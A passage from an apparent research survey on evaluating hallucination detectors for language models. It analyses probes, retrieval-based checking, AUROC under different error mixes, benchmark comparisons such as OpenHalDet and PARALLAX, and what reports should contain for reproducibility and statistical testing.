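All of these TruthfulQA scores come from answers supplied by the benchmark. Llama may have to process the claim that breaking a mirror brings "seven years of bad luck" even if it assigns high probability to the truth. Its activations could then reflect a conflict between the answer and what it has learned, which a probe could detect. An operator most needs a detector when the model itself gives the false answer, and in those cases there may be no conflict.

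A probe can have a high AUROC on the misconceptions a benchmark supplies and still fail completely on those the model has itself learned as true, because AUROC averages over the false answers. In an invented example, the model has learned 10% of the benchmark's misconceptions as true. The probe's AUROC is 0.95 on the other 90% but only 0.20 on these, which means it usually ranks them as more likely to be true than the true answers. Its overall AUROC is still 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, almost exactly the score on Qwen2.5-72B.

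A probe's ability to flag a learned falsehood probably depends on whether the model has also learned the correction. If the training text included both the claim about Gates and its correction, the activations may contain traces of the correction even when the model answers "Bill Gates". Simhi and colleagues' steering experiment makes this plausible, since editing activations corrected some errors without supplying the fact. If the model has learned only the claim, its activations for "Bill Gates" should resemble those for a correct answer such as "Canberra", so a probe has no information for telling the false answer from the true one.

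With enough labelled examples, a probe might still learn that claims about famous dropouts, or claims that sound like folk wisdom, are often false. It would then flag some misconceptions, but it would also wrongly flag true claims of the same kind.

A direct test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts, then apply it to misconceptions that the model repeats however the question is worded, with equally stable correct answers for comparison. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe doesn't separate learned falsehoods from learned facts. A higher score would mean that the activations contain information about truth that the model's answers don't show. PARALLAX doesn't include this test. Its closest result is for a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval's deliberately written falsehoods, which scored 0.602 on TruthfulQA. That score is uncertain because the table reporting it gives DRIFT scores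 that don't match those in the main results.

### Do internal signals catch persistent errors?

In the tests on live answers described in the previous section, Kim and colleagues found that detectors reading internal states caught more persistent errors than detectors reading the wording of replies. The internal-state detectors also caught a larger share of persistent errors than of semantic illusions, whether the labels came from one paraphrase or thirty.

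The way the methods are grouped makes this comparison weaker than it seems. The verbal group contains two methods, UQ Heads and VUF, and the internal group contains four: UQ Heads, SenD, IRIS and a method based on attention sinks. Because UQ Heads is in both, the groups differ only in VUF on one side and the other three methods on the other. VUF may not be purely verbal either, since its paper's title calls verbal uncertainty "a linear feature", which suggests a direction in the model's activations.

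Three other methods use attention patterns or differences between layers, but Kim and colleagues group them with methods that lack an uncertainty signal. The result therefore doesn't compare detectors that can access activations with those that can't. Like the miss rates, it lacks a false-alarm rate for correct answers.

The persistent errors may also be mostly repeated guesses. If a model assigns every obscure French painter to Paris, its activations may show that it doesn't recognise the painter's name. It should recognise the name "Bill Gates", so a signal that exposes the guess about the painter could easily miss a misconception about Gates.

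### Checking claims against retrieved pages

External evidence is the obvious remedy when a model has learned only the falsehood, because a web page can contain a correction that the model lacks. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested a typical system for this. It splits the answer into claims, retrieves the five passages closest to each one with a sentence encoder, and uses an entailment classifier to estimate whether each passage supports the claim:

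support for a claim = the highest value of P(passage entails claim) × relevance among its passages

detector score = 1 − average support over all claims

If a claim names an invented printer brand, the system should find no page that supports it, so the support is near 0 and the score is near 1. The system should therefore catch many fabrications, although it would also flag true claims too obscure to appear in its sources. Misconceptions are harder to catch because, by definition, people have written them down many times.

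Suppose the claim is "Bill Gates did not finish high school" and the search returns these passages (the numbers are invented):

| Passage | P(entails claim) | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biography that mentions his high-school graduation | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| An article about his departure from Harvard | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| A list of billionaires "who never finished school" | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

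Adding the list raises the highest product from 0.08 to 0.72 and lowers the detector's score from 0.92, a clear warning, to 0.28. The biography contradicts the claim outright, but the formula counts only support, so one page that repeats the misconception outweighs any number of pages that correct it. If each retrieved passage independently has a one in ten chance of repeating the misconception, a set of five contains at least one such passage 41% of the time.

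Retrieval can make this worse because the encoder looks for passages that resemble the claim, and a page that repeats a misconception may be a closer match than one that corrects it. Articles that debunk a superstition usually state it first, and the software might retrieve only that part. The software may also find no support for a true denial and give it a high score, because few pages state, for example, that nothing special happens when a mirror breaks. A formula that also counted contradictions would help with the Gates claim, but it would still need a way to decide which pages to trust.

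### What happened on TruthfulQA

Cherif tested this system on 50 TruthfulQA questions with four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.38, so the system ranked answers the wrong way more often than not. Cherif then flipped the scores and reported an AUROC of 0.62.

The original 0.38 is compatible with chance, because only 14 of the 200 answers counted as correct and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.54. The scores were nearly constant at about 0.94, so the system found almost no support for any claim, true or false. It seems more likely that the retrieval or entailment step failed altogether than that pages repeating misconceptions were the main problem, since such pages should have given many false answers low scores.

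The labels are also doubtful. At its best, GPT-3 answered 58% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, so 7% is surprisingly low even for small models. Cherif appears to have labelled answers by matching them with the reference answers, which could have marked correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently.

On the pooled answers from all three of Cherif's datasets, correcting the scores by flipping them turned a ranking slightly better than chance into one slightly worse. The flipped scores have an AUROC of 0.454, which means that the original ones had 0.546.

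Cherif also reports a reversal for semantic entropy, and suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions but phrase correct answers in varied ways. If so, this is the reversal predicted by the arithmetic in the previous section. But on TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most, the original AUROC was about 0.55, so there was no reversal. The clearest reversal, an AUROC of 0.30, came from school science questions on which only five of 200 answers were wrong.

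### Would a judge with search do better?

A language model with access to search could replace the entailment classifier. It could read a whole article, detect when the author quotes a superstition to correct it, and give a medical reference work more weight than a list of trivia. It could also use a contradiction as evidence against a claim.

However, a judge that shares the tested model's misconception may dismiss the pages that correct it, as some judges in Lee and colleagues' tests rejected references that conflicted with what they had learned. The judge's search terms also matter, since a search for "billionaires who didn't finish high school" is more likely to return the misconception than a search for "Bill Gates education".

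Kim and colleagues provide some indirect support for using outside evidence. Methods that use external knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods that intervene during generation or check the answer afterwards corrected almost none. But only three methods use external knowledge, and only one of them, DRAG, builds on retrieval. The 20% figure also measures how often a method produced the right answer, whereas a detector only has to recognise a wrong one.

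TruthfulQA can give misleading results for any detector that searches the web, because its questions and answers are public and a search may return the answer key. Researchers would have to block pages that reproduce the benchmark. They could also test finding evidence and judging answers against it separately, since TruthfulQA lists a source for each question. Giving the detector that source would show whether it can recognise a misconception when it has good evidence. Repeating the test with an open search would show how much its performance drops when it has to find the evidence itself.

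## Why does the ranking of detectors change between benchmarks?

If one detector is better at catching fabrications and another is better at catching misconceptions, the first will rank higher on a benchmark made up mostly of fabrications, and the second will rank higher on one made up mostly of misconceptions. The rankings would differ even if both benchmarks were flawless.

### The error mix

Take a test set with fabrications, misconceptions and one set of correct answers. AUROC compares a random false answer with a random correct one. The false answer is a fabrication with probability w, where w is the share of fabrications among the false answers, and otherwise it is a misconception. Averaging over the two cases gives

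AUROC = w × AUROC on fabrications + (1 − w) × AUROC on misconceptions

Both AUROCs on the right use the same correct answers, and each additional error type would add a term. The toy example from the first section follows this rule. Two of its three false answers ranked above every correct answer, and the third, the Gates answer, ranked above one in three of them, so the overall AUROC was 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 7/9.

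The next table applies the formula to two invented detectors.

| False answers in the test set | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 80% fabrications | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 62.5% fabrications | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 30% fabrications | 0.585 | 0.715 |
| Misconceptions only | 0.45 | 0.70 |

On a benchmark with 80% fabrications, detector A scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81 and leads detector B, which scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.74. With 30% fabrications, B leads by 0.13. If w is the fraction of fabrications, the detectors tie when 0.45 + 0.45w = 0.70 + 0.05w, which gives w = 0.625. The mix can reverse their order only because each detector is better on one type of hallucination.

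The ranking can also change on a single benchmark when the tested model changes. Suppose a model makes 80 fabrications and 20 misconceptions, and its successor makes 16 fabrications and the same 20 misconceptions. Fabrications fall from 80% to 44% of the errors, so B overtakes A (0.72 to 0.65) if each detector's score on each type of error stays the same. A detector chosen for the old model may therefore be the wrong choice for the new one.

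### Pooled datasets break the formula

No benchmark described earlier covers both error types, so researchers may want to pool two datasets, each with its own correct answers. The formula no longer holds for the pooled data, because AUROC also compares false answers from one dataset with correct answers from the other.

Suppose a detector gives every fabrication in the first dataset a score of 0.9 and every correct answer 0.6. In the second dataset, it gives every misconception 0.5 and every correct answer 0.2. It ranks each dataset perfectly, so any weighted average of the two AUROCs is 1. But if the datasets are the same size and half the answers in each are false, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the misconceptions score lower than the first dataset's correct answers, and those pairs make up a quarter of all pairs of false and correct answers.

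Pooling can also raise a score, as it did for Dubanowska and colleagues' rule that flags every business description in RAGTruth.

Keeping the datasets apart avoids the mixed pairs, but it doesn't show whether a lower score on TruthfulQA comes from false answers that look certain or from correct answers that look uncertain, as in the example of the ten true replies about broken mirrors. Isolating the effect of the error type requires comparing both types of error with the same set of correct answers.

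### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

The error mix is one of several things that differ between benchmarks. Belikova and Rykov put them all into one formula for the score S of a detector d on a benchmark B:

S(d; B) = average of μ( Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ ) over all (x, y, E, ℓ) in B

Here x is the question, y the answer, E the available evidence and ℓ the label. The detector produces an output d(x, y, E), the step Π converts it into the form that the benchmark requires, and the metric μ compares the result with the label. (Read literally, the formula averages over single answers, which suits accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of answers, so for AUROC the average has to run over pairs.)

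They conclude that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks' definitions of hallucination, units, labels, conversion steps, metrics and mixes of test items are all "sufficiently compatible". They give no test for sufficient compatibility, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a way to correct a score.

The easiest step to overlook is converting a detector's scores for individual claims into one score for the whole answer, which is needed when the benchmark labels only whole answers. Suppose one answer has nine claims scored 0.1 and one scored 0.9, and another has ten claims scored 0.3. Averaging makes the second answer look worse (0.30 against 0.18), while taking the maximum makes the first look worse (0.90 against 0.30). Cherif's retrieval system averages over claims and SelfCheckGPT's entailment version uses the highest sentence score,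 so a benchmark of long answers with one error each should favour SelfCheckGPT's rule.

The ranking also depends on how software splits an answer into claims. "Gates, a high-school dropout, founded Microsoft in 1975" contains one false claim out of two, or out of three if the date counts as a separate claim. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against comparing claim-level results from different splitting methods.

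Changing the labels alone can reverse a ranking, as it did for perplexity and semantic entropy in *The Illusion of Progress*. Changing the number of false alarms the operator allows can do the same.

### The same questions and the same model

Two of the large comparisons allow a more direct check than most, because both tested detectors on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used supplied answers, while Li and colleagues had the model generate its own.

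| Detector | AUROC in Hussain and Kantarcioglu | AUROC in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| PRISM | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.78 |

MIND ranks sixth of seven in one study and first in the other. The studies differ in both the source of their answers and how they trained the detectors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained MIND on substitute labels derived from the model's uncertainty, and trained the semantic entropy probe to predict semantic entropy from activations. Li and colleagues trained both detectors directly on answers labelled correct or false. SAPLMA was trained on correct-or-false labels in both studies, and its score differs by only 0.06 between them. This suggests that the training labels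 explain most of the change in ranking and the source of the answers explains less, although nobody has varied one while holding the other fixed.

### OpenHalDet's rankings

Li and colleagues remove many of these differences within a single study. For each model and dataset, all 16 detectors score the same answers and are evaluated against the same labels. The 17 datasets include trivia, reading comprehension, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. The four main models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the study also includes Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets.

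The top detector still changes from dataset to dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM leads on seven datasets, including SQuAD and RAGTruth. MIND leads on three, including TruthfulQA, and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT leads on two, including TriviaQA.

To show whether TruthfulQA stands out, the next table averages the published scores separately for two groups of detectors. Five detectors use token probabilities (perplexity, self-evaluation, semantic entropy and two other entropy measures), and five are probes trained on labelled answers (SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM, the semantic entropy probe and ICR Probe).

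| Model | TriviaQA, probabilities | TriviaQA, probes | TruthfulQA, probabilities | TruthfulQA, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Both groups of detectors score lower on TruthfulQA, but the ones that use probabilities lose far more on every model. The probes lead by at most 0.05 on TriviaQA, where they trail on the smallest model, and by at least 0.11 on TruthfulQA. They had much less training data for TruthfulQA, roughly 460 answers against 5,900 for TriviaQA, judging by the sizes of the test sets on Llama-3.2-3B.

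We would expect this pattern if TriviaQA's errors are mostly guesses and TruthfulQA's are mostly misconceptions, but it isn't proof, because Li and colleagues did not label errors by type. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could also learn that denials tend to be correct there, which perplexity cannot learn. Running the six-feature text classifier from *judging by the cover* on these live answers would show how much of the probes' lead such cues could explain.

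The pipeline appears to flip reversed scores, which makes the table harder to interpret. Perplexity's 0.62 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B could have been 0.38 before flipping. If so, the detectors that use probabilities are worse on TruthfulQA than the table shows, and the change in ranking is larger.

The exact ranking is also uncertain because TruthfulQA's test set is small. On Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA's 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.82, entirely above perplexity's, so the gap between those two is probably real. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT has an interval from 0.57 to 0.76, which overlaps both.

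On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the detectors' order on TriviaQA and their order on TruthfulQA is 0.64, where 1 means the same order. For two ordinary question sets, SQuAD and HaluEval's questions, the correlations with TriviaQA are 0.73 and 0.83. The ranking therefore changes somewhat more on TruthfulQA than on the ordinary sets, but the difference is modest.

On nine of the 17 datasets, the published scores for HaloScope, another detector that reads activations, are the same for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to a hundredth of a percentage point. This suggests a copying error. The group averages above don't include HaloScope.

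### Thirty-seven models and a mirage

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets. They used 37 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding methods to generate answers for two of the datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied documents. Their figures for agreement with labels come from existing responses in the other two, HaluEval and Begin, another set of document-based conversations, so these figures don't test detectors on the answers they generated.

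The table shows four of their methods. Critic is an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 acts as a judge. Q² generates questions from a response and checks whether the document gives the same answers. The ensemble combines five of their metrics, including these three.

| Responses | Critic (weighted F1) | GPT-4 (weighted F1) | Q² (PRAUC) | Ensemble (PRAUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU part | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
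| Begin, TC part | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin, WoW part | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, weighting each by how common the label is. PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision at every level of recall. Scores on one measure can't be compared with scores on the other, so comparisons are valid only within the first two columns or within the last two.

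Critic beats GPT-4 on two of the three Begin parts but performs roughly at the level of random guessing on HaluEval. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute its success on Begin to its training on dialogue, but that can't be the whole explanation, since it did worst of all on HaluEval's dialogues. Combining metrics didn't produce a stable detector either. The ensemble has the best PRAUC on two sets of responses, but it scores 0.42 on HaluEval's dialogues, below the 0.50 that Kulkarni and colleagues give for a random baseline.

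Unbalanced labels can make a weak metric look good. Two of the weaker metrics seemed to agree well with better ones on the CMU and TC parts of Begin, but both flagged every response as a hallucination once Kulkarni and colleagues had set the thresholds to maximise weighted F1. Most responses in those parts are labelled as hallucinations, so flagging everything is usually right. A detector that can't tell hallucinations from correct answers can therefore rank well on one benchmark and poorly on another that has more correct answers.

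They conclude that GPT-4 is the most reliable choice, and its scores vary less than the others'. However, its average of 0.74 is a weighted F1 and the ensemble's 0.72 is a PRAUC, so we can't tell from those averages which is better.

The study provides little evidence about error types because its agreement figures measure whether a document supports the output, and they leave out TruthfulQA, the one dataset aimed at misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Gemma models often declined to answer, and these refusals gave them poor scores on a metric of similarity to reference answers but good scores from Critic and GPT-4.

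### Does a probe carry over to another dataset?

Dubanowska and colleagues found that probes trained on one RAGTruth task did little better than chance on the others. In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a wider version of this test, training their probe, DRIFT, on each of six datasets and testing it on all six, again with Llama-3.3-70B. Rows show the training data and columns show the test data.

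| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
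| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

Most scores for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another are close to 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind (supplied or live answers), and give HaluEval to HaluBench (0.725) as their example, but their own classification puts these two datasets in different kinds. The better explanation for the score is that HaluBench takes about two-thirds of its samples from HaluEval, so this pair may hardly test transfer.

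The probes trained on MedHallu, Legal and RAGTruth score between 0.307 and 0.346 on HaluBench, which is further below chance level than random variation would explain, even if the test set had only 100 answers. They apparently learned a cue that goes with false answers in their training data but with correct answers in HaluBench. Someone using such a probe on new data without labels would have no way to notice this reversal.

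The probe trained on TruthfulQA scores only 0.595 on TruthfulQA itself, so it had learned little that could transfer to other test sets. Its row in the table is therefore weak evidence that a probe trained on misconceptions doesn't detect other errors. Besides conflicting with the main results, the table shows the probes trained on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench scoring within 0.001 of each other on four of the six test sets. Two probes trained on such different data should not agree that closely, and a mistake in the software seems more likely than coincidence. The table also covers only one detector, so it can't show how a ranking changes.

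### Is an average over benchmarks worth reporting?

An equal-weight average of AUROCs is the probability that a false answer scores higher than a correct one when both are drawn at random from the same randomly chosen dataset. This is useful to an operator whose traffic resembles an equal mix of those datasets, but few will have such traffic. TruthfulQA is one of 17 datasets in OpenHalDet, so a detector whose AUROC on it fell from 0.80 to 0.50, which is chance level, would lose less than 0.02 from its average.

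Rankings based on average scores are also fragile. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA has the highest average, ahead of PRISM by less than 0.002, although it leads on only two datasets and PRISM leads on seven. On Qwen3-8B, SAPLMA averages 0.757 and MIND 0.742 across 17 datasets. That lead depends on HotpotQA, where SAPLMA scores 0.95 and MIND 0.58. Without HotpotQA, MIND leads by 0.752 to 0.745. All 17 published HotpotQA scores for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/64 or halfway between two, which suggests that they are based on only 64 pairs of a false and a correct answer, for instance eight of each. A small number of answers may therefore determine which of the two detectors has the higher average.

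Averaging a detector's scores across benchmarks is reasonable when the benchmarks share a definition, a labelling method and a metric, and when the weights reflect the errors the operator expects. If one detector leads on every benchmark, averaging is harmless but unnecessary. When the order changes between benchmarks, or when the mix of errors in actual use is unknown, researchers should report a separate AUROC for each error type, using the same correct answers each time, along with the number of false answers of each type.

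Given such a profile for the two hypothetical detectors, a law firm mainly worried about fabricated precedents would choose A. Because A does slightly worse than chance on misconceptions, a health service worried about popular myths would choose B, as would an operator who doesn't know the mix of fabrications and misconceptions and wants to avoid the worst case.

A profile splits the false answers into smaller groups, which widens the margins of error, but large differences can still be detected. With 40 misconceptions and 150 correct answers, the 95% interval would be about 0.60 to 0.80 for B and 0.35 to 0.55 for A.

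## What must a report contain for others to reproduce the comparison?

Two laboratories can test the same detector on the same benchmark and get different AUROCs because they used different prompts, judges or rules for handling refusals. A reader can trace the difference only if both laboratories published those choices. A reporting standard therefore has to cover the data, the generated answers, the labels, the detector and the results, and each item it requires should prevent a known failure.

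Three recent papers each propose part of such a standard. Li and colleagues offer a shared procedure in OpenHalDet, Chen and colleagues list seven properties a benchmark should have, and Kim and colleagues advise on how to define and report error types.

### Data

Anyone who trains a detector on the deliberately noisy labels for TRIVIA+ has to say which release and which set of labels they used, because the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify them. Chen and colleagues describe four sets for their benchmark in a May 2026 preprint but three in the abstract of the July conference version.

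Reports should also list every item's identifier and whether it was used for training, validation or testing. OpenHalDet shuffles each dataset with a fixed seed, can cut it to a maximum size, and switches to another split if the requested one is missing. The seed reproduces a selection only if the original list is unchanged, and removing even one question may change which items are selected. With identifiers, readers can also check whether two answers to the same question were placed in different splits, which is one possible cause of the reversed score on TruthfulQA in PARALLAX.

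A report must also state how its questions were selected, because selection can affect the hallucination rate. To build TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference, because they expected more hallucinations there. They left the answers unchanged, but the resulting hallucination rate of 35% is not an estimate of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. The filter may also favour long answers, because ROUGE penalises them.

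The generated answers are the most useful thing to publish. In their comparison of benchmarks, Chen and colleagues mark four (HILT, DelucionQA, HaluEval-Wild and FACTS) that don't release the models' answers. Anyone who uses these benchmarks must generate and label new answers, and so has a different test set. OpenHalDet's software saves every prompt, answer and label. In the appendix on their public repository, Li and colleagues list the scripts for producing answers but don't mention the answers themselves.

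Activations are harder to share than text because they take up much more space. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers per token, so the activations for one token take up about 1.3 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Two thousand answers of 20 tokens each would take up about 52 gigabytes. Publishing only the activations from the layer that a probe uses would reduce this to about 0.7 gigabytes.

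### Generation

A report should give each model's exact version and numerical precision. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed model weights to 4 bits so that the largest models would fit in memory. This compression produced invalid activations for Qwen3-32B on TruthfulQA, so they repeated that extraction at 8 bits. Because they disclosed this, readers know that one of the twelve models' results on that dataset comes from a different setting, and that the probes learned from compressed models and might behave differently at full precision.

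The report should include the prompt exactly as the model received it, with the system prompt and any worked examples. OpenHalDet uses each model's own chat format, so the final text differs between Llama and Qwen. The report must also state whether the prompt allowed the model to decline to answer, a choice that made a large difference to Kim and colleagues' labels.

A report needs to list the decoding settings for the main answer and, separately, for any extra samples. OpenHalDet draws the extra samples at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts sampling at each step to the most probable tokens that together have 90% of the probability. If a report omits these settings, readers can't tell whether agreement between samples reflects the model's certainty or a setting that prevented variation.

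Researchers should report seeds too, but the saved answers are a more reliable record. The same seed can produce different text on other hardware, because small rounding differences can change a token and everything after it.

### Labels

If a judge labels the answers, the report must include the judge's exact version, prompt and raw output. Li and colleagues publish their judge's prompt with its examples, ask the judge for a one-sentence reason with each label, and store failed cases separately. They state that no human has certified the labels.

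People should then check separate random samples of the answers the judge labelled correct and those it labelled false. The report should give the four resulting counts as well as a kappa, because readers can use the counts to estimate how much labelling mistakes raise or lower an AUROC. If people agree with 90 of 100 "false" labels, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate is about 83% to 94%. Misconceptions need a separate check because the judge may have learned the same falsehood as the tested model.

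Using the same judge for training and test labels creates another problem. OpenHalDet's supervised probes are trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels and scored against them too. If that judge tends to mark correct denials as false, a probe can learn to do the same and be scored as correct. Chen and colleagues avoid this by having people label the test answers and providing noisy labels only for training. They found that labeling errors tied to particular kinds of sample hurt detectors significantly, unlike random ones.

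The published data should include abstentions under a separate label, and the report should state how many there are and the rule for identifying them. OpenHalDet's judge looks for an explicit statement that the model doesn't know. Another judge might also count "I am not sure, but maybe 1813" as an abstention, which would change both the number of false answers and the AUROC.

Reports that use the re-elicitation test need to publish the paraphrases, because a label depends on which wordings the researchers tried. Kim and colleagues also ask for a convergence curve, which shows whether the labels have stabilised. They plot both the agreement between labels and the entropy of each question's success rate, which is zero if the model always or never answers correctly.

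A laboratory that writes only the recommended ten paraphrases can't see whether its labels would still change at 20. Writing 30 for every question, as Kim and colleagues did, takes a lot of work. It would take less work to write 30 for a random subset of questions, draw the curve from those, and use ten for the rest.

### The detector

The report should list every signal the detector uses, how many samples it draws, and what data it was trained on. Li and colleagues list MIND as unsupervised in an overview table, although they trained it on labelled answers. A reader who saw only the table might compare MIND with perplexity as if neither had used labels.

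A report should also describe any changes to the original method. Li and colleagues, for example, report that they replaced the usual entailment model in semantic entropy because it didn't run on their system. Kim and colleagues asked the researchers behind the 14 methods they tested to run the experiments themselves. This reduces the risk that an implementation differs from the original method, but outsiders still need the code to repeat the work.

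Layers, thresholds, the sign of the score and other settings should be chosen on validation data. OpenHalDet chooses the sign on the full test set, which raises the average AUROC of detectors that do no better than chance. Its published HumanEval scores for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with a test set of 10 answers of one kind and 23 of the other. With so few answers, a random detector's AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.11. Always choosing the better sign raises that average to about 0.59. With 50 false and 200 correct answers, the average would be 0.54.

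Running time is easy to misreport when detectors share saved data. OpenHalDet's timing table is supposed to include the time needed to prepare a detector's inputs. Most detectors that draw five extra samples took between 434 and 453 seconds for up to 100 answers. The table lists only 5.1 seconds for SAR, which needs the same five samples, probably because the software reused samples it had already saved. A report should therefore give the number of extra model calls and tokens per answer, the time on named hardware, and whether the time includes sampling.

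### Results

A report that gives an overall AUROC should also give a separate AUROC for each error type, calculated with the same correct answers, and the number of false answers of each type. Readers can then recalculate the overall score for a mix of errors closer to their own. The report should also include the AUROCs of a text-only control and of answer length, so readers can judge whether a high score might reflect only the wording of the answers.

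Operators need recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 10%. Researchers should choose the threshold on validation answers and report the false-alarm rate it produced on the test set. If 20 of 200 correct test answers score above the threshold, the underlying rate could be from about 7% to 15%.

Researchers should also publish a file with one row per answer, giving the answer's identifier, text, label and error type, and its score from each detector. Others can then calculate almost any statistic the report left out.

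### How uncertain is an AUROC?

Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error from the AUROC, A, and the numbers of false and correct answers, F and C:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (F × C)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random false answers both score higher than the same correct answer, and Q₂ the probability that one false answer scores higher than two random correct ones. With A = 0.70, F = 50 and C = 200, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The standard error is then about 0.044, and the 95% interval (A ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.61 to 0.79.

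| False answers | Correct answers | Standard error at AUROC 0.70 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.094 | 0.51–0.89 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.044 | 0.61–0.79 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.042 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.65–0.75 |

Collecting ten times as many correct answers hardly narrows the interval, because there are still only 50 false ones. Readers therefore cannot judge a report's precision from the total number of answers alone. Li and colleagues give totals with their intervals, such as 154 answers for TruthfulQA, but not how many of those answers were false.

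The formula also supports the earlier suspicion that Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored more than the 20% of answers they held out. For SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, scoring only that 20% would give an interval from 0.70 to 0.80, but the published interval, from 0.727 to 0.773, is consistent with scoring all 1,634 answers. They may have combined scores from several rounds of training and testing. Or they may have scored answers used in training, which would make the AUROC too high.

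Researchers can also estimate an interval with the bootstrap, by resampling the test set with replacement and recalculating the AUROC each time. Li and colleagues do this 1,000 times per result, but note that their intervals don't cover variation from new answers, new labels or retrained detectors. Retraining a probe with several seeds takes little compute once the activations are saved, and reporting the spread of results would show how much of a small lead is due to chance.

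### Why do two detectors need a paired test?

On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu give SAPLMA 0.751 and their own probe, DRIFT, 0.729, with an interval from 0.703 to 0.753. They conclude that the two are "statistically indistinguishable" because the intervals overlap. This doesn't follow, because both probes scored the same answers. A test set with many easy answers would raise both AUROCs, and that shared luck mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

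SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Here r is the correlation between the two AUROCs across repeated test sets. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.012 and 0.013. If r were 0, the interval for the difference of 0.022 would run from −0.01 to 0.06. If r were 0.8, it would run from 0.01 to 0.04, and SAPLMA's lead would be significant. A high correlation is plausible because both probes take their input from the upper layers of the same model, but readers can't calculate r from the published summary.

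DeLong's test estimates the correlation from the scores for individual answers. For each false answer, it calculates the share of correct answers that score lower. In the toy example from the first section, these shares are 1, 1 and 1/3. For each correct answer, the test calculates the share of false answers that score higher. It then measures how strongly the two detectors' shares correlate.

A paired bootstrap answers the same question with less algebra:

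1. Draw false answers and correct answers at random, with replacement, until there are as many of each as in the original test set.
2. Calculate both detectors' AUROCs on this same draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If several answers belong to the same question, the software should draw whole questions rather than individual answers. Otherwise it treats related answers as independent, and the interval is usually too narrow. This applies to TruthfulQA's pairs of supplied answers and to TRIVIA+, in which three models answer each question. The same method can compare one detector's AUROCs on fabrications and misconceptions if each draw uses the same set of correct answers for both.

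Testing many pairs of detectors also produces false discoveries. OpenHalDet's 16 detectors form 120 pairs, so even if all 16 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about six significant differences on a single dataset, on average. Researchers should name their main comparison before running the tests, or adjust for the number of comparisons.

### Where the existing proposals conflict

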